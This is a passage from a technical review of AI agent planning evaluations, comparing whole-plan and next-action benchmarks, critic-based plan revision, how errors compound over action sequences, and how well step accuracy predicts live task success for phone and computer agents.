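GPT-5's 22-point drop is partly due to a strict rule. The judge had to mark any use of an extra tool as an error, even if it only added a pointless call to fetch a logo. GPT-5 used extra tools 115 times across 750 whole plans. Even if each use had spoiled a different, otherwise correct plan, this would explain only about 15 of the 22 points. The rest must come from other mistakes, so the longer list of tools seems to have made GPT-5 plan worse even when it didn't use the extra ones.

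### Criticism and revision

A reviewer can correct a written plan before anyone acts on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested how much this helps by having six open models answer, receive criticism and answer again. The critic was either the model itself or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each was tried with and without the list of six error types. The table shows the average change in correctness rate, in percentage points.

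| Critic | Had the error list? | Whole plans | Step-wise answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | No | +3.4 | −7.9 |
| The model itself | Yes | +21.7 | −5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | +14.8 | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | +30.8 | +4.7 |

The largest model, InternVL3.5-241B, went from 22% to 60% on whole plans when given Claude's criticism and the error list. On step-wise cases, self-criticism usually made results worse, because the models rejected good answers or invented alternatives.

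Whole plans had much more room to improve, since their scores started between 9% and 31%, compared with 60% to 79% for step-wise answers. The error list also matches the categories the judge grades on, so some of the gain may come from telling the models how they will be graded. Without the list, self-criticism helped little even with whole plans, and one of the six models got worse.

These results support using an outside reviewer rather than having a model check its own work. They don't show how well a human reviewer would do, since the outside reviewer was always a stronger model.

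### Whether planning first helps an agent act

A better plan is useful only if it leads to better actions, so Sun, Wang and colleagues ran three models on 200 tasks from each of two benchmarks. ToolSandbox is a simulated environment where tool calls change the system's state, and τ²-bench tests agents in conversation with users who can also act on the environment.

Each model attempted the tasks in three ways: acting directly, writing a whole plan and then acting on it, and revising that plan after criticism before acting on it. ToolSandbox scores each run out of 100 for how closely it matches the expected course of events. τ²-bench scores are average rewards, where higher is better.

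| Test | Model | Direct | Plan first | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Planning first didn't help much on ToolSandbox. It lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's score by 1.6 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by only 0.5. The gains on τ²-bench were larger, especially for Qwen3-VL-235B. But with 200 tasks, a difference as small as GPT-4o's 0.02 could easily be chance.

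Revised plans did better in all six comparisons. But the critic, Gemini 3 Pro, had seen hidden information about the right solution, including a valid sequence of actions for each τ²-bench task. It was told not to reveal any steps, but a critic that knows the answer can still identify the right flaw. An agent in actual use would have no such critic, so the comparison between acting directly and planning first is a better measure of how much planning alone helps.

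The scores for the plans rose much more than the scores for acting on them. With revision, the share of correct plans that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for τ²-bench rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but its reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. The model sees the results of its tool calls as it acts, so it can probably recover from some flaws in its plan. It can also make mistakes while following a good plan.

### An earlier study and the cost of many answers

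*m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that models did better on tool-use tasks when they wrote the whole plan at once than when they predicted one action at a time. It compared the two approaches on 882 tasks, each of which needed one to three tools, such as image classifiers, photo editors and public data services. In one task, a model had to identify a piece of clothing in a photograph and then look it up on Wikipedia. The planners were ten language models that worked only with text and left the images to the tools.

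In the one-shot condition, the model wrote the full sequence of tool calls. In the step-by-step condition, it wrote one call, received feedback and then wrote the next. This differed from a next-action question because the history consisted of the model's own earlier calls and the model had to decide when to stop.

The main measure, tool-F1, compares the tools in the answer with those in the reference. If P is the share of the model's tools that are right and R is the share of the right tools that it named, then:

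F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that names two of three required tools and then stops has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. Ma and colleagues also measured how often the model named the right inputs for each tool, and how often its plan ran without an error. A plan that runs without an error may still not do what the user wanted.

All the models had a higher tool-F1 when they wrote the whole plan, and all but Gemini Pro also produced more plans that ran. The gain in tool-F1 was largest for GPT-3.5, at 21.8 points, and smaller for stronger models such as GPT-4.

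Ma and colleagues found that models working step by step tended to end the task as soon as they received a message that a call had succeeded, without checking whether they had done everything the user asked.

The results by task length fit this explanation. On single-tool tasks, where stopping after one successful call is correct, GPT-4 chose the right tool 84.3% of the time when planning step by step and 78.6% in one shot. On three-tool tasks, it got the whole sequence right 57.1% of the time step by step and 67.4% in one shot. When the feedback also included the results of running each tool, step-by-step accuracy on three-tool tasks fell to 44.1%.

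In the Agent Planning Benchmark, by contrast, every model did better on step-wise cases. The two results are compatible because the studies set up step-by-step planning differently. Sun, Wang and colleagues gave models a recorded history of correct progress, while Ma and colleagues had models continue from their own earlier choices. Newer models also seem less likely to stop early, since they did so in only 2.0% of step-wise answers in the more recent study.

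Ma and colleagues' records also show what repeated answers cost. GPT-4 averaged 3.5 turns per task and read about 8,900 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) when it worked step by step. In one shot, it needed one turn and about 2,200 tokens. If the instructions and request take up S tokens and each completed step adds d tokens to the history, then n separate answers require the model to read this many tokens in total:

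nS + dn(n − 1)/2

A single answer requires only S. For a 12-step plan, the first term alone is 12 times as large. Long reasoning before a one-shot answer can reduce the saving, and the model may need that reasoning to plan well.

### Plans for physical scenes

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Bench*, test planning from images without any robot to carry out the plan. Of their 699 questions, 230 concern planning in several steps, and the rest cover space and time. The planning questions fall into five groups:

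- put actions in an order that satisfies stated constraints
- plan around the limited capacity of containers
- turn one arrangement of objects into another
- respect the dependencies between actions
- find a route

These tasks suit whole-plan questions because their constraints are explicit and the answer depends on the particular scene. A model can't solve them just by knowing how people usually do things. This matters because a model can write many ordinary robot plans almost as well without the images, as the earlier RoboBench results showed.

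Lu and colleagues' Causal-Plan-Bench, also from 2026, mostly tests the knowledge behind a plan. It has 1,200 questions in 12 equal groups. A model might have to explain why one step makes another possible, such as how taking the lid off a container lets a sponge reach the inside. Other questions cover what must be true before an action, what the action changes, and how to recover from a failure.

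Only one of the 12 groups requires a sequence of actions. In that group, the model watches the start of a task, reads a flawed continuation, identifies the mistake and writes a corrected sequence. Questions that call for the next step, the next several steps or a missing middle section appear only in the researchers' training data. A score on Causal-Plan-Bench therefore measures whether a model understands the links in a plan more than whether it can write one.

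| Model | Plan-Bench, planning questions | Causal-Plan-Bench, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 81.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0% | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.5% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 63.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.9% | 38.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 43.0 |
| Causal Planner | Not tested | 45.3 |

Lu and colleagues trained Causal Planner, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a million examples of the same kind, so its narrow lead over GPT-6 Astra isn't surprising. Human experts scored 87.0. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 29 points on Plan-Bench's planning questions but scored slightly below it on Causal-Plan-Bench, which is further evidence that the two tests measure different things.

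Feng and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between types of planning. Kimi K3 got 93.3% of the capacity questions right but only 10.0% of those about rearranging objects. Even Qwen3.8-Max, the best model overall, scored 58.0% on rearrangement, compared with at least 84% on each of the other four groups. To rearrange objects, a model must keep track of how its own earlier moves have changed the scene, without seeing any of the changes.

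Ten of the models could answer either immediately or after a period of reasoning. Reasoning first raised their planning scores by an average of 31.1 points, compared with 19.4 points on questions about time and 15.2 on questions about space. A whole-plan score from a model that must answer immediately could therefore badly underestimate its ability to plan.

### Facts that appear only later

The main objection to whole-plan questions is that a fixed plan can lose marks over facts that nobody could have known at the start. The objection is weaker when the same plan works whatever the missing fact turns out to be. For example, a model that doesn't know the price of the beer can still plan to read the menu and use the price it finds. But no single list of actions can cover a missing fact that changes the next action, as in the example of the closed tin.

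The Agent Planning Benchmark lets models describe unknown values, and it removes some unknowns from the task. When Sun, Wang and colleagues turned step-by-step records into whole-plan cases, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the requests to include information that had emerged only gradually. In the prompt, they also instruct the model being tested to assume that the tools work and that the task has a solution. These choices make the questions fairer but leave out much of the uncertainty an agent would face.

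Conditional plans would answer the objection, but the main tests of tool planning don't allow them. Sun, Wang and colleagues require a linear chain of calls. Ma and colleagues include only tasks with a fixed sequence and list this as a limitation. To score conditional plans, someone would have to check every branch, including those that the recorded run never took.

A model that lacks a fact can also ask for it. Sun, Wang and colleagues altered 100 whole-plan cases so that each depended on private information, such as something the user had said in a phone call. A model passed if it refused or asked for clarification, but most models usually guessed instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed in 65% of cases, GPT-5 in 40%, and several open models in about 10% or less.

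The objection is weak when the starting view shows everything. Sun, Zhang and colleagues built a planner, Uni-Plan, that predicts the image that would follow each action and searches for a good sequence before any action is taken. On four tasks of this kind, ranging from crossing a grid with traps to rearranging real objects on a table, its complete plans succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time.

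When the scene is only partly visible, Uni-Plan predicts where a few possible action sequences would lead, but it carries out only the first few actions of the best one before replanning. A test could similarly require the rest of the plan after each new observation and grade it only on what the model had seen by then. The model would still have to plan ahead, but it wouldn't lose marks for not knowing something hidden, such as the contents of a closed tin.

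Some skills, by definition, involve responding to feedback. Sun, Wang and colleagues used only step-wise cases to test what a model does after a tool breaks, because a model that writes its whole plan at the start has not yet seen a failure. In these 300 cases, the model saw an error message and had a working substitute available. GPT-5 switched to the substitute 76.3% of the time, and GPT-4o 42.3% of the time.

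## How errors accumulate over a sequence of actions

A plan of 12 actions gives a model 12 chances to go wrong. Qiu and colleagues used this to argue for testing single actions first. The effect is easy to calculate if errors are independent of each other, but real errors are not, so a model's actual success rate on full plans can be higher or lower than the calculated one.

### The simplest calculation

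Suppose a model gets each action right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single wrong action ruins the task. The chance that all N actions are right is then:

p × p × … × p = pᴺ

A model that gets each action right 90% of the time would complete all five actions of the tea task in 59% of attempts. The table shows how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

| Accuracy on each action | 5 actions | 10 actions | 20 actions |
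|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

By the same formula, a model needs an accuracy of 0.5^(1/N) on each action to complete half of its N-action tasks. That is 87.1% for 5 actions, 93.3% for 10, 96.6% for 20 and 99.3% for 100.

### One, two and three actions ahead

The Agent Planning Benchmark allows a direct test of the formula. Sun, Wang and colleagues asked 12 models for the next one, two or three actions in partly finished tasks, with 300 cases at each horizon. The judge fails an answer if it finds an error in any action, which matches the formula's assumption that one wrong action ruins the answer. The benchmark therefore tests the other assumptions, that errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

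The table compares four models' scores with the formula's figures, which are in brackets. Each model's one-action score serves as p.

| Model | One action | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-30B | 60.3% | 35.0% (36.4%) | 21.0% (22.0%) |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 59.0% (54.3%) | 40.0% (40.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.7% | 74.3% (68.3%) | 50.7% (56.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% | 83.7% (74.5%) | 70.3% (64.3%) |

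The formula fits the scores fairly well. Across all 12 models, scores averaged 4.6 points above the formula's values at two actions and 1.3 points above at three. Some of the gaps may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's six-point gap at three actions is just over one standard error, though its nine-point gap at two actions is more than two standard errors. The models also answered the same questions, so a slightly easy set of two-action cases would have raised all their scores.

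Several models' scores fell far more between two actions and three than between one and two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.7 points between one action and two, then 17.7 points between two and three. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.3 points and then 23.7. Under the formula, the second loss should be slightly smaller than the first.

The share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that broke an explicit constraint rose from 3.3% at two actions to 21.7% at three. Constraints in this test include the required output format, so the model may simply have had trouble formatting three actions as instructed. Whatever the cause, its accuracy per action was not constant.

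Accuracy also depends on how far the task has progressed. Sun, Wang and colleagues asked 12 models for one action at early, middle and late points in recorded tasks, and eight did worse late than early. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77.0% early to 67.7% late, while GPT-5's rose from 77.7% to 81.7%. The models' own earlier mistakes can't explain the declines, because the history they were given came from a checked record.

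Stopping too soon explains some of the errors. GPT-4o tried to finish prematurely in 0.7% of early cases and 8.0% of late ones, and Qwen3-VL-30B did so in 0.7% and 12.0%.

### Errors that fall on the same tasks

The formula underestimates how many tasks a model completes when its errors are concentrated in the harder tasks. Suppose a model gets every action right in half of its tasks and gets each action right 80% of the time in the other half, so its average accuracy is 90%. If each task takes ten actions, the model completes all the easy tasks and 10.7% of the hard ones, or 55.4% overall, while the formula gives 34.9%. If each task takes 20 actions, the model completes just over half of them, compared with 12.2% under the formula.

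Without an assumption about how errors cluster, average accuracy only sets limits on success. If a model's accuracy over its own attempts averages p, the chance that it gets all N actions right lies somewhere between these two values:

1 − N(1 − p) and p

The lower limit, which can't go below zero, applies when no attempt contains more than one error. The upper limit applies when every failed attempt is wrong at every step. For ten actions at 95% accuracy each, the success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. At 90% accuracy, it could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

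The formula's estimate can be far from a model's measured accuracy on whole plans. The next table compares the estimates for 11 actions, calculated from three models' accuracy on single actions, with how often the same models wrote correct whole plans for tasks of 11 to 15 steps.

| Model | Single actions | Formula for 11 actions | Whole plans of 11 to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 3.8% | 28.5% |
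| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.3% | 3.8% | 25.8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.3% | 1.1% | 15.8% |

If its errors were independent, Qwen3-VL-32B would need about 91% accuracy per action to write 28.5% of 13-step plans correctly, but its step-wise accuracy is 74%. The difference is probably due partly to errors clustering and partly to the stricter grading of step-wise answers.

Factors other than length also affect how hard a plan is. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 18.7% on plans of 6 to 10 steps but did better on plans of 11 to 15 steps. The mix of tasks may differ between the two groups. The model wrote correct plans for 49.0% of tasks with video but only 18.9% of tasks with text alone.

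It is unsafe to estimate a whole-plan score by raising a next-action score to the power of the number of steps, because a model that writes a whole plan may work out the structure of the task once and then get most of the steps right or wrong together.

### Errors that a model can repair

A wrong action often doesn't ruin a task. Someone who looks for a cup in the wrong cupboard loses a few seconds and tries the next one.

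Suppose a model notices when an action has failed and can retry it once, with the same chance of success, p. Its chance of completing each action is then 1 − (1 − p)². For a model with 90% accuracy, the retry raises this chance to 99%, which raises the success rate over 20 actions from 12.2% to 81.8% (the top and bottom rows of the first table).

Retries rarely work this well, because the failure must be visible and leave everything as it was. In the robot experiment by Naouali and colleagues, GPT-5.5 went on to lift the object in only 27% of the attempts in which a grasp failed. If a model with 90% accuracy per action repaired 27% of its errors, its effective accuracy would be 92.7%, and it would complete about 22% of 20-action tasks.

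Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, built three simple games in which mistakes have different costs:

- In ListWorld, the model shortens a list by removing items from left to right. It has no way to put an item back, so a wrong removal is final.
- In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a value. Opening the wrong branch wastes a turn but does no other damage.
- In GridWorld, it finds a route across a grid with holes. Stepping into a hole uses up part of a fixed budget.

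A computer can work out every best action in these games, so a step counts as accurate if it matches any of them. Rakhsha and colleagues found low success rates on long tasks despite high step accuracy, and they attribute this to compounding errors. The gap between step accuracy and success rate varied by game. They also point out that tasks that allow retries can be easier to complete than one would expect from step accuracy.

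An execution test lets a model repair its errors if the environment allows it, but a whole-plan question doesn't. A series of next-action questions in effect corrects every error before the next question, because each question gives the model the recorded history instead of its own earlier answers.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

A wrong action can also make later ones harder to get right. A person who finds a cup of hot water without a teabag would just add one. A model trained only on videos of people making tea in the right order has had no examples of this situation, and it may choose a worse action.

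Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's actions. Suppose the learner's error rate is ε, averaged over the situations the expert meets, and the task has T steps, each with a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). Ross and Bagnell proved that the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

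In the proof, the learner faces the same situations as the expert until its first mistake, so its chance of making that mistake is at most ε at each step, or Tε over the whole task. The recordings give no information about how well it will do after that. In the worst case, it incurs the full cost on every remaining step, and at most T steps remain. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most Tε, which doubles when the task doubles in length. In the worst case, where a mistake also causes errors in later steps, the extra cost roughly quadruples. For example, a learner that has a 1% error rate and gets every step after its first mistake wrong will on average get 2.0 steps wrong in a 20-step task and 7.2 in a 40-step task, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 if its mistakes didn't spread.

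The bound matters for next-action questions because they measure something very close to ε, the error rate in situations that a person reached. Once T reaches 1/ε, the bound is as large as the worst possible outcome and guarantees nothing. GPT-6 Astra scores 69.3% on EgoPlan-Bench2, which is an error rate of 30.7%. If ε equals that rate, the bound guarantees nothing for tasks of four steps or more.

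This is a worst case, and a model may do far better in practice. Many mistakes are easy to recover from, and training can include them. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell let the learner act, asked the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, and added the answers to the training data. With this method, the extra loss grows roughly in proportion to T if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. Current models that train by trial and error in simulated environments also learn from the results of their own actions.

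### Errors that a model sees in its own history

Language models also get worse after a mistake for another reason, which applies even when the next step is no harder than the last. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this cause in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning.

The model receives a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first.

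Each turn was scored by the change from the last total the model reported. If the correct total is 40 but the model said 50, and the next number is 7, then 57 counts as correct. One error therefore doesn't make the following turns wrong, and a fall in turn accuracy means the model is making new errors.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run without errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken about 69 turns. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did these tasks separately, but had difficulty doing both while keeping track of a total.

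To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. If the history is entirely correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the history's length. Length reduced the smaller models' accuracy, but three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, remained nearly perfectly accurate.

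Errors in the history also lowered the large models' accuracy, which kept falling as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

Thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, didn't have this problem. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. It could also be because their training rewards success at the task more than producing a likely continuation.

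Other remedies worked less well:

- Gemma3 models still suffered from errors in their history when they wrote out their steps in response to a prompt.
- An instruction to recheck the total each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled the space available for text. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from it and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.
- Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but only because the last total contains everything the model needs. A household robot that forgot its history might no longer know whether the kettle was full.

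The running total is an artificial task, so the researchers also read records of failed runs on three more realistic tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (a text game about household tasks), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 20% on GAIA (a test for general assistants). These figures are rough, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its own history or may lack the skill to do anything else.

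A next-action question with a recorded history matches the condition in which every earlier answer is correct. If a model is prone to self-conditioning, its score on these questions therefore measures its accuracy before it makes any mistakes of its own. The difference between that accuracy and its accuracy after mistakes is probably small for current models that reason before answering, and larger for models that must answer immediately. When a model writes a whole plan, an early mistake stays in the text it reads while writing the remaining steps.

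### What accuracy on single actions is worth

Qiu and colleagues are right that a model needs to predict single actions accurately if it can't repair its mistakes. Its success rate over a sequence can't be higher than its accuracy on the action it gets wrong most often. If it adds the teabag at the right time in only 70% of attempts, it can make tea properly in at most 70% of them.

However, high accuracy on individual actions isn't enough to ensure success on a full sequence. Models with the same average accuracy can have very different success rates, depending on how their errors cluster and what they do after making one, and testing actions separately measures neither of these.

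Small improvements matter most when accuracy is already high. Rearranging pᴺ gives the number of actions, H, that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The sequence length H at which a model has a 50% chance of success is 6.6 actions at 90% accuracy per action, 13.5 at 95% and 69 at 99%. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one action to H, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35. When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles H.

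In their last experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six.

If errors were independent, the first three results would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% per word. In a test of 1,000 separate additions, GPT-5 would make an average of 0.1 mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4 would make 0.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would make 2. These differences would be hard to detect, even though GPT-5 can handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro can.

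Agents are also completing longer tasks. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues cited measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that the length of software task leading models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, report rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. To complete a long task, an agent must either make very few errors or catch most of those it makes. Single-action questions become less informative about how rarely an agent errs as accuracy approaches 100%, and they test whether it can catch its errors only if the recorded history contains a mistake to repair.

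## Whether next-action accuracy predicts finishing a task

Models that choose better single actions usually finish more tasks, but the correlation is too weak to rank models of similar accuracy. *UI-S1* reports that two phone agents, AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-S1-7B, chose the recorded action in 69.2% and 68.2% of steps, respectively. On AndroidWorld, where an agent operates a working phone system, AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed 16.4% of the tasks and UI-S1-7B completed 34.0%.

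Most of the evidence comes from agents that operate phones, computers and websites, where researchers have both large sets of recordings and live environments to run the same models in.

### The objection to recorded histories

Qiu and colleagues argued that next-action questions simulate how people decide as they go. But a model answering these questions doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its choices, as people do.

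Next-action questions don't test whether a model can recover from its own mistakes. If a model switches on an empty kettle in a real kitchen, it has to detect the problem and switch the kettle off. In a set of next-action questions, the same mistake loses one mark, and the next question shows a filled kettle.

Test recordings may also contain few mistakes by anyone else. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, collected recordings of people using computers and kept those with errors so that models could learn to spot and correct them. But for their test, AgentNetBench, they checked 100 tasks by hand and removed redundant actions.

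A model's own history can also hold information that a recorded one lacks. One AndroidWorld task requires an agent to open a picture of a receipt in one app and type its contents into a file in another. UI-S1-7B wrote the date, item and price in its reasoning, and they were still available when it typed the file's contents. A recorded history that lists only taps and typed text would not include those notes.

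### Copying the pattern of past actions

A model can also score well on recorded histories by continuing the pattern of past actions while making little use of the current view. Imitation learning researchers call this the copycat problem, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Experts often repeat an action from one moment to the next, so a model that sees recent observations can achieve a low error rate by inferring the expert's last action and repeating it.

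If a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds and then driving for 30 seconds, a test that samples it once a second yields 59 questions with an earlier action in the history. Always repeating the last action gives the correct answer to 58 of them, but a car that followed this rule would never start moving.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a related failure in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. A driving system that can see the brake light on the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the light is on. The rule works on recordings, because the light comes on when the driver brakes. When the system itself drives, the light comes on only after the system brakes, so the rule can't make it start braking for a pedestrian.

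Simply repeating the last action is less useful in household tests, where each action is a larger step and the next one is usually different. A model could still follow a familiar script and answer "put a teabag in the cup" because that often comes after switching on the kettle. A direct check would keep the earlier frames and hide the last one. The controls on the first EgoPlan-Bench instead hid the earlier frames and kept the last one. Qwen3.5-9B hardly used the history there, so it was evidently not just continuing a pattern of past actions. The version trained on task questions did use the history, so the missing check matters most for that version.

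Phone and computer tests offer some protection against guessing because most actions are clicks, and a model has to look at the screen to know where to click. A model could more easily guess that the next action is a click, so getting the type of action right is weaker evidence than getting the location right.

### What recorded questions still measure

Next-action questions still test whether a model can use the current view, and an agent that can't will also fail in a live environment. They also show where the model fails. Wang and colleagues, for example, report separate scores for clicks, typing and knowing when to stop, while a failed live run may give only a zero for the whole task.

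Recorded questions also give more precise results for the same number of tasks. If an agent completes about half of 100 live tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 5 percentage points. If it gets 75% of 1,000 recorded steps right, the standard error is 1.4 points, or somewhat higher in practice because steps from the same task aren't independent.

The recorded screens are also the same on every run, whereas live environments vary. Wang and colleagues ran one of their models, OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, 16 times on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a working desktop. The model always chose its most likely output, and the starting conditions differed only in details such as the system date. It completed 20.1% of the tasks in a single run but 38.6% in at least one of the 16.

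### What matching a recorded action can guarantee

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, prove a theorem that links the rate at which an agent matches recorded actions to its chance of finishing a live task:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

- J is the probability that the agent completes the task in a live run.
- H is the maximum number of steps.
- M is the average probability that the agent chooses the recorded action in the recorded situations. This is its step accuracy.
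- η (eta) is the average probability, in those same situations, that it chooses a valid action other than the recorded one.
- C compares the situations that the agent meets with those in the recordings. For each step of the live run, take the probability that the agent is in a given situation and divide it by that situation's share of the recordings. C is the largest such ratio.

The theorem assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action, which excludes failures caused by a crashed app or by a series of valid but slow steps. It also assumes that the agent never reaches a situation absent from the recordings, because C would otherwise require division by zero.

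The probability of an invalid action in a recorded situation is 1 − M − η, and the probability at any step of the live run is at most C times as large. A run has at most H steps, so the chance of at least one invalid action is at most H × C × (1 − M − η). Every failed run includes an invalid action, so the failure rate is also at most this large.

The second assumption is hard to meet. Yang and colleagues treat the agent's history as part of its situation, so one unrecorded action can put the agent in a situation that the recordings don't include. The theorem gives no guarantee for such situations, which are the ones that the objection to recorded histories is about.

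The bound is also weak for an agent that stays on the recorded path. Suppose every recording of the tea task shows the same five steps. Each situation makes up one fifth of the recordings, but an agent that follows the recorded steps is certain to be in the third situation at step three. C is therefore 1 ÷ (1/5) = 5, and H × C is 25. If 2% of the agent's actions are invalid, the theorem guarantees only a 50% success rate. If errors were independent, the rate would be 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Like Ross and Bagnell's bound, this one worsens with the square of the task's length.

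The theorem is more useful for identifying why step accuracy can fail to predict success. Suppose one agent has M = 85% and η = 10%, and another has M = 70% and η = 25%. Both choose an invalid action 5% of the time, but their step accuracies differ by 15 points. A change in C can also alter an agent's success rate without changing M.

Yang and colleagues use this to explain the penalty in their training method that keeps the trained model's choices close to those of the model it started from. The penalty limits how much C and η can change during training, so a rise in M is more likely to reflect better actions.

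### Step accuracy and live success across models

Yang and colleagues also publish the largest set of results for checking whether step accuracy predicts task completion. They measured step accuracy on a corrected version of AndroidControl, after finding errors in about 20% of the original labels, and ran the same models on AndroidWorld. For the 13 single-model agents with both scores, R-squared calculated from the published tables is about 0.75, which means a straight-line fit to one score accounts for about 75% of the variation in the other.

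That is a fairly strong link, but with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.37 to 0.92. Eight of the models also aren't independent examples, because they are four base models and the versions that Yang and colleagues trained from them.

Step accuracy separates the weakest agents from the strongest but is less reliable for comparing those in between. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a step accuracy of 46.5% and completed 7.8% of the AndroidWorld tasks. Qwen3-VL-4B was only 2.8 percentage points more accurate but completed 27.0%.

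A model with higher step accuracy can also complete fewer tasks. GUI-Libra-8B had higher step accuracy than GPT-5 (64.3% against 61.3%) but completed fewer tasks (42.6% against 48.7%). On web tasks, GUI-Libra-8B matched more of the recorded steps than GPT-4.1 (50.5% against 40.1%), but its average success on live websites was slightly lower (28.0% against 29.7%). Both GPT models used a second model to locate items on the screen, so these weren't comparisons of single models. Training on recordings may also have taught GUI-Libra-8B to prefer the recorded action among several valid ones, which would raise its step accuracy without making it more capable.

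AgentNetBench reduces this problem by accepting any of several actions at each step. Its 100 tasks, 61 on Windows and 39 on macOS, average 17.6 steps. A click counts as correct if it falls inside a marked box, and typed text counts if it is close enough to the reference. The agent must also stop at exactly the right step.

Wang and colleagues report that live success on OSWorld follows a power law, meaning that it rises in proportion to step accuracy raised to a fixed power. They give no coefficient. The five models with both scores in their main results are:

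| Model | AgentNetBench step accuracy | OSWorld success within 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

A straight line fitted to these five models has an R-squared of about 0.92, mostly because of the gap between the two general-purpose Qwen models and the three models trained to operate computers. OpenAI CUA was only 6 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-72B but completed about six times as many tasks. Among the three specialised models, the least accurate had the second-highest live success rate.

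The 15-step limit also matters. Wang and colleagues expected the two scores to agree best when agents had few steps, because longer runs give agents more chances to correct their mistakes. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rose from 31.2% with 15 steps to 43.9% with 50, although the step limit would not have changed its accuracy on any recorded test.

### Similar step accuracy and different task success

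*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents on 109 recorded tasks in Chinese phone apps. The tasks had 545 steps in total, an average of five per task. A task counted as a success only if the agent matched the recording at every step. The table compares the results with p⁵, the success rate expected for a five-step task if the accuracy at each step is p and errors are independent.

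| Model | Step accuracy | Formula for five steps | Tasks with every step matched |
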